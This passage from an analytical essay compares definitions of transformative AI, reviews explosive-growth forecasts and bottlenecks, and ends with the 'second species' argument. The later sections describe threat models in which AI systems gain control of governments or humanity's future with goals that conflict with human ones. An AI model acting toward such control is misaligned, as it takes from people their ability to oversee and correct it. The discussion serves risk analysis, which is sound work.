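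Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found all of these definitions ambiguous. They asked what Dafoe would count as "radical" and what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. To address this ambiguity, they divided transformative AI into three levels.

At every level, AI has to cause change that is practically irreversible, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity meets this standard because health care and trade now depend on it, and nuclear weapons do because they permanently changed how great powers think about war. But irreversibility alone is not a demanding standard, since the QWERTY keyboard, which its inventor patented in 1878, is also nearly impossible to replace.

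The levels therefore also depend on breadth, which is the number of areas of life that change, and extremity, which is how large the changes are for their time:

- *Narrowly transformative AI* irreversibly changes mainly one area, such as warfare or education. The historical example is nuclear weapons.
- *Transformative AI* irreversibly changes most important aspects of life and society. A rise in productivity throughout the economy is one sign of it, and the examples are electricity and the internal combustion engine.
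- *Radically transformative AI* is just as broad but also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that had seemed irreversible. The examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

Electricity is therefore transformative by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition but not by Karnofsky's. This difference can make people appear to disagree when they don't. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity, and many readers consider them sceptics about transformative AI, but they forecast transformative AI in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense.

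No single technology is an example of the radical level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone considered steam, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, and changes this large seem to have come from clusters of technologies. They suggested that AI might be such a cluster, since the same underlying methods produce language processing, computer vision and robots that learn. This partly answers the objection to comparing one technology with the whole industrial revolution, though the industrial revolution still covered more areas, with advances in textiles, iron, canals, railways and farming.

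They also left open whether AI would move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons transformed warfare but did not lead directly to any broader change. If AI likewise became radically transformative without first passing through the lower levels, governments waiting for a smaller change as a warning would not get one.

### The added condition of speed

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute to Karnofsky a definition of transformative AI that requires a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but over a much shorter period. Karnofsky thought AI might transform the economy quickly, but neither of his definitions requires the transition to be fast.

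Speed has become part of how these economists describe AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Digitalist Papers Volume 2* (2025) describes change on the scale of the industrial revolution "but with far greater speed and scope". In July 2026, Brynjolfsson, Korinek, Agrawal and Tom Cunningham organised a public statement that AI could bring a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame". Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced the statement with more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later it had nearly 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026).

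Acemoglu signed the statement, although his estimate of AI's contribution to productivity is very small. His signature is consistent with that estimate because the statement says only that AI "may" become radically more powerful and "could" have this effect. Someone who thinks such a transformation is unlikely can still want governments to prepare for it.

Korinek justified including speed by saying that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI "may give us only a few years". An economy can adjust over several decades partly because young people train for different jobs from their parents'. If the change takes only a few years, workers have to retrain mid-career, and governments have to rewrite their tax and benefit systems while it is happening.

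A change the size of the industrial revolution that took two hundred years would therefore be transformative by Karnofsky's definition but not by the economists'. The economists' time limit is less clear, because "much shorter" depends on the period used for comparison. Two centuries is much shorter than the thousands of years farming took to spread. If the comparison is with the seventy years from 1760 to 1830, the change might have to happen within a decade or two.

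### Four hard cases

The table applies each definition to four imaginary outcomes. The answers are matters of judgment, and some would change with the details of the outcome. For Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, the table gives the level each outcome would reach.

| Outcome | Karnofsky, general definition | Karnofsky, detailed definition | Dafoe | Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Brynjolfsson and colleagues |
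|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is as useful as the internet | No | No | Borderline | Transformative | No |
| AI cures most diseases but leaves work unchanged | Probably not | Probably not | Yes | Narrowly transformative, perhaps higher | Probably not |
| AI keeps a world dictatorship in power permanently, without economic growth | Probably | Probably | Yes | Arguably radically transformative | Unclear |
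| AI could do most jobs, but hardly anyone uses it | Not yet | Yes | Yes | Radically transformative | Not yet |

The disagreement about the internet is over the size of its impact. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list it among general-purpose technologies, which puts it at their middle level with electricity. Under Dafoe's definition, its classification depends on whether it radically changed wealth and power or only reorganised some industries.

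Curing most diseases would be one of the greatest achievements in history, yet it might not count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition. To match the 36 years of life expectancy gained with industrialisation, AI would have to raise today's world average well above 100, which would probably require slowing ageing as well as curing diseases. Even then, only one of Muehlhauser's six measures would have changed as much as it did after 1800. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone concentrated on examples in which breadth and extremity rise together, so their levels do not handle this case well either, as the change would be extreme but mostly limited to health. One could argue for a higher level, since a population of centenarians would have to change its families and pensions too.

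Karnofsky included surveillance and autonomous weapons in his detailed definition, but wrote that whether a leap in surveillance counted would depend on how it played out. A permanent world dictatorship seems extreme enough to qualify, since it would permanently change the nature of civilisation. Dafoe lists "robust totalitarianism" as one of four catastrophic risks from AI, and imagines lie detectors, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere shifting power from the public to its leaders. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use surveillance as an example of narrow transformation, though they accept that it could have much wider effects if it led to lasting authoritarian rule. It might even count as radical transformation by their criteria if it reversed a spread of democracy that people had thought permanent.

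The dictatorship is hardest to classify under the economists' definition. They borrow the comparison with the industrial revolution, which would include it, but most of the indicators they propose are economic, such as productivity, wages and new industries, and a dictatorship might barely change those. The same three economists have since adopted a definition that clearly excludes the case. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they now define transformative AI by an increase in total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average.

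AI can count as transformative before anyone has adopted it if the definition refers to what AI could do rather than to what it has done. Karnofsky's description of jobs covers systems "capable of" the work. Dafoe refers to AI that "could lead" to radical changes, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone require only the "potential" for them.

### Objections to defining AI by its effects

People can confirm an effect only after it has happened. Nobody in 1800 could have shown that Watt's engine was part of an industrial revolution, because its main contribution to productivity came decades later. A government that wants to know whether current AI is transformative may have to wait until the answer is no longer useful.

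Because no one can be certain in advance what a system will lead to, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define transformative AI by its potential. They named larger language models as a plausible route to their middle level. But almost any technology has some potential to change the world, and they do not set a minimum probability, so two people could agree on every fact about today's language models and still disagree about whether the models are transformative.

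Karnofsky meant the detailed definition to help people judge whether transformative AI existed at a given time. It works best for jobs, because researchers could give an AI system a sample of the tasks that people did in 2016 and compare its costs with those of human workers. It helps less with research and surveillance, because those descriptions still refer to a transition that has to happen before anyone can apply them.

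Brynjolfsson and colleagues would follow many indicators at once, without expecting a sharp boundary in any of them. The indicators include wages and productivity, as well as share prices and long-term interest rates, which can move early because they reflect what investors expect. This is probably the most practical approach for a government. But it relies partly on investors' expectations, and share prices and interest rates would move the same way if those expectations were wrong.

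Another objection is that the word "precipitates" obscures how much time may pass between the AI and the transition. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that Open Philanthropy meant only that there was a decent chance that an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution would be more or less "locked" in within its forecast period, not necessarily that the impact would have arrived by then. A forecast of transformative AI could therefore come true in a year when most people's jobs and incomes looked ordinary.

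This makes sense for a grantmaker, who can do little about an outcome once it is inevitable. But historians cannot easily date such a moment, even with hindsight. Heron's steam engine did not lead to industrialization. The industrial revolution may have become inevitable with Watt's patent in 1769, with the railways, or only around 1870, and some historians would say it was never inevitable. The economists' speed condition does not help, because it limits the length of the transition but not the delay before it. Forecasters could avoid the problem by giving two dates, one for when the AI will exist and one for when most of its effects will have occurred.

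The last objection is that the term mixes capability with impact. *Transformative AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry that repeats Karnofsky's wording, describes the term as referring to AI's effects, whereas AGI and superintelligence refer to abilities. But many writers use it for abilities too. One definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collected, from the political scientist Michael Horowitz, covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but "falls short of achieving superintelligence", so the most powerful AI would not count as transformative.

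Economists have moved in the same direction. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* uses the term for systems that can automate essentially all work. In September 2025, Brynjolfsson told economists at a Stanford conference to assume that transformative AI already existed and work out the implications for their own subjects. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's introduction to the resulting book, *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describes the technology as Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of AI systems that match or exceed the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and work 10 to 100 times faster.

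Economists have a good reason to define transformative AI by its abilities, because this leaves open the question of whether it would multiply economic growth. If they defined it as AI that multiplies growth, the answer would be yes by definition. In one chapter of the book, Ben Jones argues that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators' approval and people's willingness to adopt the results.

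Karnofsky would presumably reply that the two usually go together, since he thought AI that met his detailed definition would quite likely cause a transition as well. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly dispute this prediction about how societies adopt technology. If the cognitive work they expect AI to automate accounted for more than half of the world's wages in 2016, and AI can do it unaided at a similar cost, their forecast fits Karnofsky's description of transformative AI in terms of jobs. But they also expect people to move to other work over several decades, so the same forecast may not meet his general definition.

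## Economic growth as the test of transformation

Whether a change is "comparable to the industrial revolution" is a matter of judgment, so several forecasters use the growth rate of the world economy instead. A growth forecast is easier to check, because statistical offices publish growth figures, and easier to argue about, because economists have models that predict them. The most common threshold is "explosive" growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate.

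### The thresholds in use

To estimate when transformative AI might arrive, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra defined it in a draft report as AI that makes world output grow by about 20 to 30% a year. She gave this about a 50% chance of happening by 2050 and 80% by 2100. These probabilities are high for such an extraordinary claim, and Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined whether economics gave good reason to reject them. Using a threshold of 30% annual growth, he concluded that economics gave no good reason to do so.

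Cotra has also worded her definition as software that causes "a tenfold acceleration" in world growth, assuming people use it wherever it would be profitable. Kokotajlo quotes this version in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The assumption makes the definition a test of what AI could do, whereas Davidson's threshold refers to growth that actually happens.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth to measure the speed of the transition. He calls the transition slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow transition would mean growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

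Economists have also used a lower threshold. In 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues listed 30% growth as one of many possible indicators of transformative AI. Their later definition, total factor productivity growing at three to five times its historical average, is much less demanding. If productivity normally grows by 1% a year, it would have to grow by 3 to 5%, and output would grow by that much plus whatever extra investment adds.

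The table shows how long an economy takes to double at various growth rates. The last column shows how long income per person would take to rise 33-fold if it grew at the same rate. On DeLong's preferred figures, it rose that much between 1800 and 2000.

| Growth a year | Where the figure comes from | Time to double | Time to rise 33-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Income per person in the richest countries since about 1870 | 35 years | 177 years |
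| 3% | World output since 1900 | 23 years | 118 years |
| 10% | Nadella's benchmark | 7 years | 37 years |
| 20% | Lower end of Cotra's range | 4 years | 19 years |
| 30% | Davidson's threshold | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| 100% | Christiano's one-year doubling | 1 year | 5 years |

Ordinary growth of 2% a year would therefore repeat the gain since 1800 by about 2200. On DeLong's unadjusted series, which shows an eightfold gain, repeating the gain would take only 105 years, compared with 8 years at 30% growth. Anyone who defines transformation by size alone must count ordinary growth as transformative, given enough time.

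A growth rate is an incomplete test of transformation unless it specifies how long the growth must last. One year of 30% growth adds less to output than an ordinary decade at 3%, which adds 34%. The world would look much the same after one year at 30%, but not after ten, when output would be almost 14 times as large.

### Growth modes and fitted curves

Growth of 30% a year is far outside past experience. China averaged 9.5% between 1979 and 2018, while catching up with countries that had already developed the technology. The main historical reason to take 30% seriously is that growth has sped up enormously before.

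The economist Robin Hanson's 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity* describes history as a series of growth modes, in each of which the world economy doubled at a fairly steady pace. It estimates a doubling time of about 250,000 years under foraging, 900 years under farming and 15 years under industry. The economy thus grew nearly 300 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and 60 times as fast under industry as under farming. If a fourth mode sped growth up by a factor in that range, the economy would double every three weeks to three months, much faster than at Davidson's threshold.

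But two transitions are too few to establish a pattern. The modes also give no reason to expect a fourth, or to expect that AI would start it.

Davidson describes a smoother acceleration. He uses estimates in which growth in world output first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of these tenfold increases took 6,400 years and the second about 500, so a simple extrapolation puts the next one, to 30%, within a few decades. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model to output since 10,000 BCE. Its median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% chance that the year falls between 2034 and 2065. The fitted curve reaches infinite output in 2047, so it must stop applying before then.

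The ancient data are too rough to support forecasts this precise, or to show whether growth rose smoothly or in steps. Like DeLong's series, they rest largely on guesses about population. Roodman's model also underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution and overpredicts it since 1960. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration.

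Davidson still thinks that a feedback between population and ideas explains much of the long acceleration. One piece of evidence is the economist Michael Kremer's comparison of five regions isolated from one another. Their ranking by level of technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE. Two rankings of five regions would match by chance only once in 120 times, but Eurasia also started with better plants and animals to domesticate, which could explain part of the ranking.

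### The argument for explosive growth

A more persuasive argument starts from what causes growth. It has four premises:

1. In the long run, growth comes from new ideas.
2. New ideas come from researchers.
3. AI will be able to do the work of researchers and of other workers.
4. People can spend part of what AI produces on more AI.

Ideas have a special role in growth because any number of people can use the same one. If the world built a copy of every factory and doubled its workforce, output would roughly double. This wouldn't require new inventions, because the new factories could reuse existing designs, such as the design for a solar panel. If the designs improved as well, output would more than double. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

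According to Davidson, increasing returns created a feedback loop before about 1880. Better methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Then families in developed countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose. Extra output made people richer instead of increasing the population, and growth settled at a steady rate. If AI systems could replace human workers, extra output could again increase the supply of labour.

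Korinek, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, makes a similar argument in terms of scarcity. Land limited output in farming societies, and labour has limited it since industrialisation. AI and robots could remove the labour limit, because factories can make more of them. In the transformative AI scenarios he modelled with Donghyun Suh, output rises more than tenfold while wages collapse.

The simplest equation for how research produces ideas comes from the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Written as a growth rate, it is:

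g = L^λ / A^β

Here g is the growth rate of technology, L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Suppose λ and β are both 1. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology halves the growth rate. To keep growth constant, the number of researchers must double every time technology does. Something like this happened over a period of about 80 years, when the number of researchers grew exponentially while growth in income per person stayed roughly constant.

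Once AI does the research, L depends on A, because better technology increases the supply of AI labour. Suppose each 1% improvement in technology adds k% to research labour. Growth speeds up if λ × k is greater than β, and slows down if it is smaller. If λ and β are both 1, growth speeds up only if each 1% improvement in technology adds more than 1% to research labour.

Robots that could do every job might meet this condition through investment alone. If each robot's output, after running costs, pays for a tenth of a new robot every year, the robot workforce grows by 10% a year. If technology improves until each robot produces twice as much, the workforce grows by 20% a year. Some of the robots do research, so technology improves faster too.

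This is also Davidson's reply to the objection that ideas are getting harder to find. The models already account for this, and with realistic parameter values the growth in AI labour outweighs it. He accepts that growth may have stopped accelerating because ideas became much harder to find, rather than because families became smaller. But when he looked into this, the models suggested that growth would have kept accelerating if population had kept rising with output.

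If a growing number of researchers has sustained growth until now, the same equation implies that, without advanced AI, growth should slow as the world's population levels off. Davidson gives about a 75% probability to this explanation of recent growth, and considers stagnation as plausible as explosive growth. AI might therefore make growth much higher than it would otherwise be while the total stays near 2%.

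The third premise is the most demanding because it covers physical as well as mental work. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at more than 30%, and the chance that it would then cause explosive growth at more than a third, so the probability of both is just over 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts now give an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Using their figure would raise the result to about 27%, but their definition of AGI leaves out physical jobs, so it does not meet Davidson's condition.

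### Bottlenecks

Suppose AI can instantly do the tasks that take up 80% of working time, but nothing can speed up the other 20%. Even if every worker moves to the remaining tasks, output can rise at most fivefold. A fivefold rise over ten years means growth of 17% a year, but over fifty years it means only 3% a year, the world economy's recent rate.

Growth economists call the slow tasks weak links. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a single rubber seal failed. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links. Computers can calculate almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate.

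Jones's best evidence comes from computing. In a passage that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes, he notes that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The American economy kept growing at about 2% a year over that period.

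Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) measures how automation has affected American growth. Within individual tasks, the productivity of machines and other capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The benefit of moving a task from people to machines therefore keeps growing, and the machine's productivity relative to labour's doubles after about 24 years. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

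Their forecast is still modest. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that it puts output about 4% higher by 2040, with any growth explosion becoming detectable only some time after 2100. The numbers come from a preliminary draft, and Jones does not rule out a faster outcome. In the published version of his article, he calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate.

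A bottleneck that rules out unlimited growth can still allow a transformation. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of AI that automates 99% of the work of carrying out tasks, leaving people to check the results. It treats the last 1% as enough to prevent a "singularity", in which growth becomes unlimited. But if checking takes 1% of working time and everything else becomes instant, output can rise a hundredfold. That is three times the gain since 1800 on DeLong's preferred figures, and over ten years it would mean growth of 58% a year.

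Growth depends most on how quickly the remaining share of human tasks shrinks. Each time that share halves, the limit on output doubles. To sustain growth of 30% a year by this route alone, AI would have to take over about 23% of the remaining work every year. After ten years, people would do only 7% of the original tasks. Drawing on an earlier model by Philippe Aghion and two co-authors, Davidson notes that automating a fixed set of tasks and then stopping boosts growth only temporarily.

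*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and three colleagues in which growth can explode despite the bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement over bottlenecks is more about speed than about economic theory. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, also disputes his assumptions about speed. Jones's fastest scenario, in which everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, reaches growth of 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then because he thinks automation will come sooner.

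Firms might also redesign their work to avoid a slow task, as factories did when they removed the overhead shafts. Davidson adds that the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be huge, and that it could be enough for one country to do so. But people may keep doing some tasks, such as caring for the elderly, because customers prefer it, and other tasks depend on physical experiments or on moving materials. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, though he says he had spent very little time on the question.

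### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop should appear in AI research before in the wider economy, because AI developers use their own systems and much of their work is programming. Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure it in September 2026. They asked whether there could be "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps accelerating without more human researchers or more computer chips.

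Their condition is that the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve for each 1% increase in research effort. The second is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve, and the third is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable.

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while researchers and computing have also tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. On past data, tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points. On these figures, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus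 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of 9% per point. Meeting the threshold throughout would have required a ninefold gain.

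Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, equivalent to 2 to 4% per point. Even a correct estimate of workers' productivity would overstate the gain in research, because research also needs computing power for experiments.

But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms are becoming ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, below their own figure of 9%. That 9% is also an average over 16 points, which can hide a recent increase. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over just the last four points, it would have grown 19% a point over that stretch. The calculation suggests that progress is probably not yet self-sustaining, but small changes in the estimates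 it uses could reverse that conclusion.

Developers' own measures are rising quickly. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Claude's decisions about AI research were better than human researchers' 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

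The comparison of research decisions is the most informative of these, because choosing what to try is one of the tasks that could slow automated research. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, as the small rise in finished software elsewhere shows. OpenAI's figure measures how much AI work the company uses rather than what that work achieves, and the share may have started near zero.

Several bottlenecks could slow the loop. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and other work outside the final training of its models, so even if AI came up with experiments faster, a shortage of chips might still delay them. Some improvements also have a natural limit. If a piece of software already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, AI can make it at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates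 for a while and then stalls because of whatever AI cannot improve.

Making automated researchers cleverer may not be enough either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates improvements in what AI can do from improvements in how little computing power it needs. More efficient AI lets a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, so efficiency plays the role that population growth played in earlier economies. Each doubling of total research effort must at least double the supply of AI research labour. Otherwise each round of progress adds less research labour than the next round needs.

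Forecasters have been cautious about an acceleration. In a METR study in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast concerns what AI could do, and such a system would still need chips and experiments.

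Faster AI research does not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. AI is easiest to train where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, so it might become excellent at improving algorithms while remaining mediocre at running a warehouse. Cunningham and colleagues think such a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### Growth forecasts

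The forecasts in the table cover different periods and use different measures, so they are more useful for seeing the range of opinion than for finding a consensus.

| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Growth experts in a survey that Davidson cites | World income per person grows by 2.1% a year until 2100; each gave a 90% chance that it stays below 5% |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | AI adds about 1% to American GDP over ten years |
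| More than 5,000 business executives, 2026 | AI raises their firms' output by 0.8% over three years |
| Jones and Tonetti, 2026 | Output 4% higher by 2040 |
| Davidson, 2021 | More than a 10% chance of explosive growth by 2100 |
| Cotra, draft report | 50% chance by 2050 of AI that drives growth of 20 to 30% |
| Bayesian Investor, 2026 | Growth of at least 30% by 2040 |

Jones and Tonetti's 4%, spread over 14 years, is about 0.3 percentage points a year. Bayesian Investor expects AI to add roughly a hundred times as much to the growth rate by the end of the same period, so averaging the two would give a forecast that neither side believes.

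The survey of growth experts is weaker evidence than the agreement among them suggests. The organisers showed them data for the twentieth century but nothing about earlier accelerations or advanced AI, and did not ask directly about explosive growth. The experts also rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. Their answers mostly describe how growth would continue if nothing unusual happened.

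The executives know their own firms, and nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected productivity or employment over the previous three years. They are less likely to know what future models will do. But their forecast is evidence against a sudden acceleration before about 2029, because they would have to buy the technology and reorganise their firms around it.

### What GDP misses

GDP misses much of the value of free AI services, as it did with the free parts of the internet. Cunningham and colleagues report that when researchers recently asked people how much money they would need to give up AI chatbots, the answers implied benefits well above the companies' revenue. The economist Noah Smith writes in an essay for Asia Times that he sometimes felt bored as a child but, because of social media, never does now. He thinks growth figures matter only because they usually rise along with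 things people care about.

In Korinek's scenarios, a tenfold rise in output coincides with collapsing wages, so GDP could pass every threshold while most people who live on their wages become poorer. Korinek also suggested to Davidson that a virtual economy of AI systems might grow by 30% a year while the human economy it traded with grew more slowly. Whether that counted as explosive growth would depend on how statisticians treated trade between machines.

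Laws can also keep growth low while AI becomes very capable. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"*, a forum post, suggests that governments might prevent AI from changing industries such as housing and medicine. They might still allow it in intelligence work or weapons design, where it could change the balance of power between countries with little effect on output.

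Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued in a 2020 essay that forecasters should care most about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. This could easily come before economic growth accelerates. Speeding up the world economy requires designing products, building factories and competing with established firms, while gaining control of a government might take much less time and far fewer AI systems.

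His historical example is European conquest. Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and it was already fairly clear who would shape the following centuries. World growth did not pick up much until around 1850, so anyone watching only world output would have noticed the change about 150 years late.

A commenter on the forum copy of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* objected that growth was already rising by 1700, when world population was growing by about 0.18% a year, up from 0.09%. Kokotajlo agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better measure, but thought most of his argument still held. The commenter is right that the acceleration had begun, but nobody alive in 1700 could have detected a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

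Jones reaches a similar conclusion about timing, although he expects much slower growth. Weak links delay the benefits of AI because nearly all of them have to improve before output rises much. But they can bring the dangers forward, because breaking one link may be enough to do great damage. His example is someone using an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system.

A high price could produce the same order of events. Kokotajlo imagines a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Almost no employer would use it to replace an office worker, so it would barely affect GDP. But a government or a large company might well pay that much for strategic advice, and could come to depend on it for irreversible decisions.

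## The rise of the human species as the comparison

The comparison with the rise of the human species, which Silver's scale puts at level 10, is mainly about who is in charge, which growth figures do not measure. It suggests that superintelligence might leave people in the position that other animals have been in since people appeared.

### From Good's machine to the "second species"

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would probably begin before 2000. He welcomed the prospect, and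 began the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. His one condition was that it be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought Good had passed over the most disturbing consequence. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, wrote that the machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He predicted "change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth" because of how quickly such machines could adapt. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection works. People can imagine an action and reject it without trying it, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds to surpass people in the same way. He said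 he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later used the small difference between human and chimpanzee brains to argue that AI might improve very suddenly. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that the survival of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that human survival could come to depend on machines in the same way.

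Richard Ngo gave the argument its current name, the "second species" argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). His version consists of four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with human ones, and the AIs will end up in control of humanity's future. Ngo claimed only that there is a significant chance of all this if nobody makes a concerted effort to prevent it. In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith shortened the argument to one premise, that AGIs would be like a second and more powerful advanced species, and the conclusion "That's scary". He admits this is far from airtight, but he often uses it when he has two sentences to explain the risk.

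### Control with and without growth

Economic growth and a change of control can occur separately. Vinge thought that rapid technical progress without superhuman intelligence would produce "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". People might find such a world bewildering but would still control it.

Humans came to dominate other animals while their economy barely grew. They spread across the world as foragers, and anyone tracking their output would have noticed no change, yet their spread affected mammoths and gorillas more than any later event. An AI takeover could likewise happen during years of ordinary economic growth, as Kokotajlo argued using the example of Cortés.

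### How large the original change was

One way to measure human dominance is by weight. *Circling the drain*, an article on the extinction crisis, compares the total weight of vertebrates about 11,000 years ago, when farming began, with their weight in 2015. The table converts the article's percentages into tonnes, on the assumption that people weighed as much on average 11,000 years ago as they do now.

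| | About 11,000 years ago | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 4 million | 7.3 billion |
| Weight of people | 0.2 million tonnes | 430 million tonnes |
| Weight of domestic animals | Close to zero | 1,410 million tonnes |
| Weight of wild animals | About 300 million tonnes | 19 million tonnes |
| Total | 300 million tonnes | 1,850 million tonnes |

People's share of the total weight rose from less than 0.1% to 23%, and people and their animals together now make up 99%. These figures exclude birds, amphibians and seals. They must also exclude fish, which outweigh all mammals combined, so they are roughly figures for land mammals.

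The starting figures are uncertain. The table implies that the total weight of large land mammals, including people and livestock, rose sixfold. A widely cited estimate by Bar-On and colleagues, discussed in *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, puts the rise at about 4.5-fold. If the original total weight of wild mammals was twice what Bar-On and colleagues assumed, the rise was only a little over twofold. Biologists also disagree about the total weight of today's wild mammals. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) rejected a method that gave 55 million tonnes for 158 species, a figure they considered unreasonably high. But even 55 million tonnes would be only about 3% of the total, so this dispute makes little difference.

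However, weight is a poor measure of control. Cattle, pigs and other domestic animals together weigh more than three times as much as people, but people decide where they live, when they breed and when they die. A species can be very numerous because another species finds it useful.

Most of the change in the table also came from farming and industry. The world had about 900 million people in 1800, so seven eighths of the increase came after that. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and for more than 95% of that time there were probably never more than a few million people. Yet before farming began, people had already reached every continent except Antarctica, and many of the largest mammals in Australia and the Americas had died out. Scientists still disagree about how much hunting and climate each contributed to these extinctions. If hunting was a main cause, a species that made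 up less than a thousandth of the total weight of land mammals had already helped drive many others to extinction.

The comparison with the rise of humans gives almost no guidance on how fast AI could change the world. A change ten times as fast could still take 30,000 years. Vinge and his successors expect AI to bring a similar change within years or decades, but they base that timing on how AI works rather than on the human precedent.

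### The argument by steps

The version of the argument that leans most on human history has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities.
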